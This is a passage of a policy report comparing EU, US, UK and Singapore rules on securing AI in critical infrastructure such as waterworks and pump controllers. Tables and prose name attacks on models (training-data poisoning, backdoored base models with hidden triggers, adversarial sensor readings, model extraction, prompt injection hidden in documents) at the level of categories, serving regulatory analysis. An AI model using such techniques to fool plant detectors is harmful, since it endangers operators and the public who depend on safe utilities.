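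The exclusion covers only products intended solely for cybersecurity, so a supplier could not rely on it if its brochure also promised warnings of dangerous tank levels. A lawyer could also argue that failing to detect an intruder endangers people, and that the amended article on classification therefore overrides the preamble. The Commission's final guidelines could clarify its position on this, but only a court could give a binding interpretation.

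### When a plant becomes the provider

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A waterworks that trains a high-risk model for its own use is therefore a provider.

A waterworks can also become a provider by changing a product's purpose. If a designated waterworks connects a pump-maintenance model to the dosing controller and this makes the model high-risk, the waterworks takes on the provider's duties. The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not require a new assessment in this case.

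Under the European Union's July amendment, the original supplier must then provide technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so suppliers have a reason to put that prohibition in every contract. A waterworks that ignored it could take on all the duties of a provider without any right to the information needed to fulfil them.

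### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist unauthorised people who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists five threats specific to AI. The examples are not from the article.

| Threat | Meaning | At the waterworks |
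|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone manipulates the training data | Attack records labelled as normal |
| Model poisoning | Someone manipulates a pre-trained component | A supplier's base model with a hidden trigger |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | False water levels that look plausible |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone extracts secrets about the model or its data | An intruder copies the detector by studying its answers |
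| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model itself | A detector that can't see two sensors drifting together |

Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. Prompt injection isn't listed, but the general duty to resist manipulation is broad enough to cover it.

Article 15 uses the word "appropriate" without specifying how much knowledge of the system a provider must assume an attacker has, or what detection rate is good enough, so the provider must make these difficult decisions. In one experiment by Erba and colleagues, a detector flagged far less of an attack when the attacker knew how the detector worked. The security levels in IEC 62443 do describe the attacker's skill and resources.

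A fixed requirement, such as a 90% detection rate, might be excessive for a tank with a float switch and far too low for a chemical reactor. Flexible wording also leaves room for protections outside the model, but it could lead two authorities to opposite conclusions about the same detector.

Responsibility for false data is also unclear. If an attacker replays last night's sensor readings, the detector may correctly recognise them as normal. Its supplier could argue that the model made no mistake and that the plant should have protected its sensors. This argument is weak if the supplier knew the detector would be used to find attackers who control sensors, since the replay still alters what the system reports about the plant. It is stronger if the supplier's instructions required a trusted sensor connection and the plant didn't provide one.

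### The draft standard prEN 18282

A harmonised standard could define "appropriate" more precisely. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing one, prEN 18282, to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. In May 2026 they sent a draft to their national members, which include Germany's DIN, for an enquiry that ran from 15 May to 14 July.

The public part of the draft contains its table of contents, scope, principles and definitions. It would have providers work through these steps:

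1. Describe where and how the system operates, and what needs protection.
2. Identify vulnerabilities, threats and the resulting risks.
3. Choose measures for each of the threats in Article 15, with separate measures for generative AI.
4. Test the system, including its resistance to poisoning and adversarial inputs.
5. Document the risks, measures, tests and instructions for users.

The testing chapter has headings for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and for acceptance criteria. Article 15 leaves these details open, but the public part of the chapter contains no values for them. If the final standard lets each provider set its own criteria, tests will be easier to compare, but the standard will not establish how well a detector must perform.

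The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This fits altered photographs better than false sensor readings, which can be far from the true values. A broader definition of model evasion, with no size limit, would cover those readings. The draft also defines prompt injection, whether typed in directly or hidden in documents.

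If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers can use an alternative as long as they justify it in their documentation. The draft states that no measure can eliminate all risk. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a provider that follows it would still have to secure the passwords, servers and networks around the model.

The draft standard prEN 18282 has no legal effect yet. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), some AI standards can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, and comments are then held over for the next version. If this applied to prEN 18282, providers would get the standard sooner but might have to use a version with known faults. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a note updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published standard for the Act, on quality management,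 and describes the rest as still under development.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy Article 15

A company that sells a high-risk chlorine controller would otherwise have to prove its cybersecurity under two laws. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets it use one set of evidence if all of these conditions hold:

1. The controller is both a high-risk AI system and a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act.
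2. The controller meets that Act's essential requirements for products, such as access control and secure default settings.
3. The company's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the Act's requirements too.
4. The company's declaration of conformity under the Act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Authorities must then treat the controller as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) copied this rule into the AI Act to make the rule more visible, not to change how the two laws interact.

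Under the fourth condition, a company cannot rely on signed updates and strong passwords alone, because they do not show that a model can withstand poisoned data. Under the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for such products should cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Article 12 therefore removes duplicate paperwork, but the company still needs to test the model. It must also decide what level of protection is appropriate, because the fourth condition refers back to Article 15.

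The shortcut doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, which Article 15 treats separately. If the model overdoses the water because a worn sensor is slowly drifting, that is a robustness problem, but if an attacker causes the same false readings, it is a cybersecurity problem. The company has to show compliance with both requirements, though one test with false readings could provide evidence for each.

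#### Who does the assessment

The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the cybersecurity requirements of both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Article 12 of the CRA makes an exception so that manufacturers can't use the AI Act's procedure to avoid a stricter check under the CRA.

| High-risk system | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone AI for critical infrastructure, in the Cyber Resilience Act's default class | The provider assesses it under the AI Act |
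| The same kind of AI in an important or critical product that needs an outside check | The provider assesses the AI Act requirements; the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure covers its cybersecurity requirements |
| AI in a lift, pressure equipment or another product whose safety law works alongside the AI Act | The procedure in the product's own safety law, with the AI Act's requirements added |

A waterworks' dosing model could fall in the top row, so its supplier could approve it without an outside check. The middle row would apply if the supplier combined overflow protection and intrusion detection in one product whose core function was intrusion detection.

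Makers of some products can avoid assessment by an outside body only if they use harmonised standards for product safety. If the product includes high-risk AI, they can now do so only if they also use harmonised standards, or common specifications from the European Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A delay to prEN 18282 could therefore force more makers to use outside bodies. Under the same article, however, adding high-risk AI doesn't by itself oblige a maker to use one. Makers and authorities may disagree about how these provisions fit together.

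There may also be too few qualified inspectors. Bodies that already assess products such as pressure equipment can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions, but they have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The new dates and the exemption for old designs

The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products, the date moved by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

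Some systems will be exempt from the requirements for much longer. Under the European Union's explanation of the transition rules, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. If a company sells the first unit of a dosing system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units in 2035 without meeting Article 15. Only a significant change to the design ends the exemption.

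The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter because each unit sold after 11 December 2027 must meet its requirements. It would cover the old design's passwords and updates, but the AI Act's specific duties on poisoning and evasion would not apply.

The exemption could discourage improvements. A supplier that redesigned its model to resist false readings might lose the exemption and have to comply with every other high-risk requirement. It is uncertain whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. The Commission could reduce the problem by clarifying that a change made only to fix a security weakness doesn't end the exemption.

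Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. This could help many public waterworks, but city ownership alone may not make a water company a public authority.

### Machinery

The AI Act originally applied alongside the EU's machinery law. The July amendment moved machinery to a different list, so Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. The AI Act still determines whether AI in a machine is high-risk, but the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will contain the requirements.

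The European Commission gives the example of a camera system that detects a person in a robot's work area and stops or slows the robot. Such a system remains a high-risk safety component. The Commission must now add requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a way of changing details of a law without passing a new one. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the AI Act.

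Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, which they can extend by another two. If the delegated act is late, Article 15 does not automatically apply to machinery in the meantime. Article 12's shortcut is also uncertain for machines, because it refers to AI Act requirements and procedures that no longer apply to them directly. The delegated act could solve this by including a similar rule.

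#### Protection against corruption

The Machinery Regulation has some cybersecurity rules of its own, which apply from January 2027. Under the heading "Protection against corruption", they require that:

- connecting another device to a machine, including remotely, doesn't create a hazard;
- the maker identifies the software and data that are critical for safety and protects them adequately against accidental or deliberate corruption;
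- the machine can show which software it needs to operate safely;
- the machine collects evidence of changes to that software and of tampering with relevant hardware.

These rules would require protecting the file that contains the robot's person-detection model against intruders and recording any changes they make to it. Such records could help investigators tell an attack from a fault, which is difficult at many plants today.

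The rules fit poisoning and evasion less well. If a supplier delivers a poisoned model, the machine may protect the poisoned file from further change. An attacker who puts a pattern on a worker's jacket that makes the camera miss the worker has not corrupted the software or its stored data.

A separate rule covers some of this gap by requiring control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. An authority could reasonably apply this requirement to the jacket, given the published sticker attacks on cameras. The rule also forbids changes during a machine's learning phase that could lead to hazardous situations. But neither rule lists AI-specific attacks as Article 15 does, so a maker could overlook them until the delegated act applies.

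The Machinery Regulation also requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. The requirement clearly covers a camera system that keeps learning in the factory. Manufacturers could dispute whether it covers a model trained only before sale, although an attacker can fool either kind.

### Less duplication or delayed protection

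Without the July changes, the maker of the robot camera would have had to protect the same software under the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. The European Union argues that machinery needs a simpler framework because the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act overlap. With the AI requirements in the machinery law, a maker can consider a poisoned model, a jammed brake and a broken sensor in one safety assessment.

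The main argument for delay was that companies had no standards to follow. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU businesses asked for a two-year pause, largely because standards and guidance were missing. Without agreed standards, a small supplier might spend heavily on evidence that an authority later rejects.

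According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called the political agreement a missed opportunity for deeper simplification. The consumer organisation BEUC criticised it for weakening key protections.

The argument about duplication is strong for machinery because the sector has long experience with safety assessments and its regulation already covers tampering. If the delegated act reflects Article 15 fully and arrives on time, workers will lose a year of AI-specific protection but may get rules that engineers are more likely to apply well.

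The delay is harder to justify for stand-alone AI in critical infrastructure. No other EU law described here expressly requires protection against poisoning and evasion for all such systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover a model that a utility trains for itself. Even without a finished standard, providers can also test a model with false readings, check who can change its training data, and limit the commands it can send. The EU could have required a documented test of this kind from August 2026 and postponed the full assessment.

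The exemption for old designs is the weakest part of the changes. The missing standards are a good reason to give suppliers more time, but not to let them sell the same untested model for years after the standards are ready. A final sales date would have given companies time to adapt without allowing old designs to be sold for use in new plants in 2035.

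## Sector rules and voluntary guidance outside the EU

The United States has no federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act that sets security requirements for digital products in general. Most of its binding rules apply to operators in particular sectors, and agencies offer voluntary guidance to everyone else. Since 2020, however, California has required makers of internet-connected devices to include reasonable security features, such as a different password for each device.

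### Electricity, pipelines and water in the US

Suppose an American company makes a controller whose AI model adjusts the speed of large pumps, and sells it to a power plant, an oil pipeline and a waterworks.

The power plant's controller may come under the mandatory NERC CIP standards, which rate control systems by the harm they could cause. If the controller is part of a high- or medium-impact system, the plant must authorise changes to its software and check that new software comes from the supplier. A new version of the AI model would probably count as new software. These rules fit a model that keeps learning from live data less well, because its behaviour changes without anyone installing anything. The standards don't require the plant to test the model with false sensor readings. They also cover only the bulk power system, so AI that controls a town's local network is mostly a matter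 for state regulators.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates pipeline security. It relied on voluntary guidelines until May 2021, when criminals infected Colonial Pipeline's office network with ransomware and the company shut down a pipeline that carries much of the East Coast's fuel. TSA then issued directives that require owners of the most critical pipelines to separate OT from office networks, control access, watch for intruders and deal with unpatched flaws, following a plan that TSA has approved.

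TSA's pipeline directives cover any system or data whose compromise could disrupt operations. An AI pump controller on a covered pipeline would qualify and, on a plain reading, so could its training data. This scope is broader than the 15-minute test for electricity, which could miss poisoned data because its effects may not appear for months. The directives expire unless TSA renews them, and in November 2024 it proposed permanent rules.

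Water has the weakest federal rules of the three. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to electronic and automated systems, and review the assessment every five years. An AI pump controller belongs in that assessment, but the law sets no minimum protection for it. The law does not cover Braham, the Minnesota town where the July attack stopped a pump, because the town has only about 1,700 people.

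In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. A federal appeals court put the policy on hold, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

### Unfinished federal guidance on AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two projects on AI security that could fill some of these gaps, but both are voluntary and neither has produced a final document.

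NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) was open for comment until 30 January 2026. It has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in April and May, but its *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November.

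The second project builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, such as access limits and logging. A control overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them to it. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses:

- assistants based on language models;
- predictive AI;
- single agents;
- groups of agents;
- AI development.

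The overlay for predictive AI would suit most models that work near industrial equipment. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft for comment in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, but by early December 2026 the project's newest document was still an annotated outline from January. Organisations will be free to choose which of the finished overlays' suggestions to use.

NIST renamed both projects after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change documents it had already published.

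In April 2026, NIST began a third project, aimed more directly at plants. Its concept note, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, proposes guidance that would cover OT and industrial control systems. The guidance is meant to help operators choose ways to manage AI's risks and tell suppliers what they need from a model. This would be useful to a small waterworks, which may not know which questions to ask.

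The main federal measure of 2026 is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June. It encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to new models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set 90 days. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the order also calls for a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities with help from AI companies.

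Early access could let a utility search its own systems for flaws before attackers have the same model, though 30 days may be too short to patch OT. The measure protects plants from attackers who use AI, but it doesn't make the AI inside a plant harder to fool. No federal rule appears to set security requirements specifically for AI in critical infrastructure, and the current administration is unlikely to write one soon. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of AI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that in September the vice president again preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

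### The OT Cyber Coalition's report

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, on 17 November 2026, urges Congress and the administration to make keeping plants running through an attack a central aim of US policy on AI security. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the cybersecurity community. Its 18 recommendations cover stronger basic cybersecurity, AI-enabled defences for OT, and resilience during disruption.

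The coalition mainly represents companies that sell to plants. Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable founded it in 2022, and all five sell security products or control equipment. They would benefit if the government paid for AI-enabled defences. The roundtables also gathered only opinions, which can't show which measures work.

Still, other evidence supports parts of the report. The Siemens advisory of August 2026 described attackers who use AI to write tools for industrial controllers, and the SANS survey found that few organisations were confident they could run safely by hand for more than two days. The case for AI-enabled defences is weaker, because an AI tool that watches a control network is another model that an attacker can try to mislead and that the plant needs to protect.

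### From a UK code to a European standard

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. It then took the code to ETSI, a European standards body with members inside and outside the EU. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a full European Standard, EN 304 223, at the end of that year.

The code and the standard have 13 principles, which cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. They divide the work mainly between developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who put it to use. A company can be both. The table lists some of the main tasks.

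| Stage | Developer | System operator |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analyse threats such as data poisoning, and tell operators about risks that remain | Analyse threats to the whole system, and make human oversight workable where safety relies on it |
| Development | Record where data and models came from, and publish cryptographic fingerprints of model files | Justify any use of poorly documented components |
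| Deployment | Test security before release | Test the system before using it |
| Maintenance | Supply security updates, and test a major update as if it were a new model | Log activity, and look for attacks and gradual changes in behaviour |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models securely | Dispose of data and models securely |

The rule on major updates may be the most valuable one for the pump controller, because a waterworks can cite it when asking for new test results after the supplier retrains the model.

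The UK code covers AI in every sector because its requirements depend on what a company does with a model, and the attacks it addresses are much the same everywhere. The UK government pointed to risks that ordinary software doesn't have, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A hidden instruction can mislead an AI assistant at a waterworks in the same way as at a hospital. Many sectors also start from the same pre-trained models, so a developer who secures one model protects customers across those sectors.

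Because the standard is a baseline for every sector, it can't include much engineering detail. A company could follow all 13 principles and still sell a controller that lets the model run a pump at a dangerous pressure. The standard doesn't set a detection rate or the number of false sensor readings a model must withstand.

EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act, so a company that follows it is not presumed to meet Article 15. The draft prEN 18282 is intended to provide that presumption.

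### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's binding rules for infrastructure come from the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which are based on an earlier EU directive. They don't mention AI, but they require operators of essential services to manage security risks, including any from AI. Among drinking water suppliers, they normally apply only to those that serve at least 200,000 people. A separate UK law bans shared default passwords, but only on connected consumer products.

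The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend the 2018 regulations to add duties for data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). A company that remotely runs AI detectors for fifty waterworks could come under the rules as a managed service provider, even if some of its customers are too small to be covered.

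Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) notes that the requirement would cover significant security incidents that have not yet disrupted a service. An organisation that discovered an intruder had altered an AI model might therefore have to report it, even if the intruder had not yet made use of the change.

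The UK government added AI to the Bill late. On 12 October 2026, the minister for AI told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation will follow, so the practical duties are still unknown. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Such broad powers could matter for industrial AI, since many plants rely on models from abroad, but they also leave foreign suppliers unable to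 tell what they will have to do.

The Bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. In January, Comms Council UK expected the Bill to become law in the middle of the year (*Cyber Security and Resilience Bill undergoes second reading*, 2026).

### Singapore's designated systems

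Singapore combines binding rules for designated computer systems with voluntary guidance on AI. Under the Cybersecurity Act 2018, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate a computer system as critical information infrastructure if it is necessary for the continuous delivery of an essential service, such as water or energy, and its loss or compromise would debilitate that service. The owner must then assess the system's risks every year and arrange an audit at least every two years. Regulations under the Act require an initial report of an incident within two hours.

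The Act doesn't single out AI, but it would cover an AI pump controller that formed part of a designated system. Amendments that Parliament passed in 2024 address critical systems that the provider of an essential service doesn't own. The provider must obtain legally binding commitments from the system's owner, which could help if the AI runs on a supplier's servers.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published guidance on securing the model itself, *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, in October 2024. Like the UK code, the guidelines are voluntary, apply to all sectors and cover the system from planning to disposal. An operator can use them in Singapore's mandatory risk assessment, but an auditor has no fixed test for whether the model resists false readings.

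### One pump controller in three markets

Suppose the American company starts selling its AI pump controller to waterworks in the EU, the US and the UK in March 2028. The table uses the laws and dates as they now stand and leaves out the UK's unfinished Bill.

| | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Risk assessment, conformity assessment and CE marking | No federal cybersecurity check; reasonable security features in California | No cybersecurity check for industrial products |
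| Attacks on the model | Article 15 of the AI Act, if the system is high-risk | Voluntary NIST guidance | Voluntary code and EN 304 223 |
| Flaws found later | Security updates throughout the support period, normally free | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| The waterworks' own duties | NIS2, mainly for medium-sized and large companies | Risk assessment if it serves more than 3,300 people | NIS Regulations if it normally serves at least 200,000 people |

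The company's EU importer must check that the company has done the conformity assessment and that the controller carries the CE marking. Article 15 would probably also apply if the buyer is a designated critical operator and the model's failure could endanger people.

In the US, the company could legally sell the same controller without a support period or any test of the model. It might still be sued if the controller caused damage, or face action by the authorities if it advertised security features the controller lacked. In the UK, a large water company would have to consider the controller in its risk management, but the maker would have no general duty to supply updates. The Bill could change this indirectly if a regulator designated the maker as a critical supplier. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the government has also considered giving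 itself the power to ban purchases from risky vendors.

The company would probably design one controller to EU requirements and sell it everywhere, because maintaining two versions costs money. American and British customers would then get its secure default settings without any law requiring them. They couldn't count on getting services that cost the company money every year, such as security fixes. The company could provide free fixes for 15 years in Germany and charge for the same fixes in Ohio. A US waterworks large enough to bargain can ask for the EU declaration of conformity and write the support period into its contract.

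### Whether to regulate by sector

Sector rules can reflect how quickly a failure does harm, which a law covering all products can't. If an attacker stops a cooling pump at a power plant, the plant may shut down within minutes, while a waterworks with a full hill tank can keep supplying water for hours. An electricity regulator can therefore use a test of whether a failure would do harm within 15 minutes.

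The same separation can also leave gaps. DFRLab's *OT Cyber Policy* (2024) argues that US policymakers and sector agencies lack a full picture of OT and of how failures spread. A power cut can stop a water plant, so weak rules in one sector can undermine strong rules in another. Separate sector rules are also poorly suited to default passwords, which are equally easy to guess in all three of the controller's US markets and which engineers can remove without knowing anything about pipelines.

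Limits on what the AI can do fit better in rules for operators than in a general product law, provided the regulator has engineers who understand the process. A safe pump speed, for example, depends on the pipe, the tank and the people downstream, so a general product law can't set it.

### Law and voluntary practice

Voluntary guidance has a poor record on basic protections at small plants. After the CyberAv3ngers attacks of November 2023, CISA urged water utilities to change default passwords, but attackers still found them on some controllers in July 2026. A legal duty on the utilities might not have helped much either, because many have no security staff. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that operators' resources strongly affect how well they can manage AI's risks, and recommends giving poorer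 operators money, staff and data. A product rule instead puts the work on the manufacturer, which can remove the default password once for every customer.

The argument for voluntary practice is stronger for attacks on the model itself, because researchers still disagree about how to score a detector and a mandatory test could commit suppliers to a bad scoring method. The UK code became a European Standard in less than a year, while the EU's harmonised standard for Article 15 is still a draft. This is partly because the voluntary standard leaves out the hardest decision, how well a model has to perform. Voluntary guidance isn't always quick, however, as NIST's delays show.

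Governments could also make suppliers pay for losses caused by insecure products, an option between guidance and detailed rules. Martin (2026) reported in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the UK will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for such breaches. Liability would give suppliers a reason to test their models without waiting for an official method. But to claim damages, a waterworks would have to prove that an attacker had fooled the model, and most plants don't keep the records they would need.
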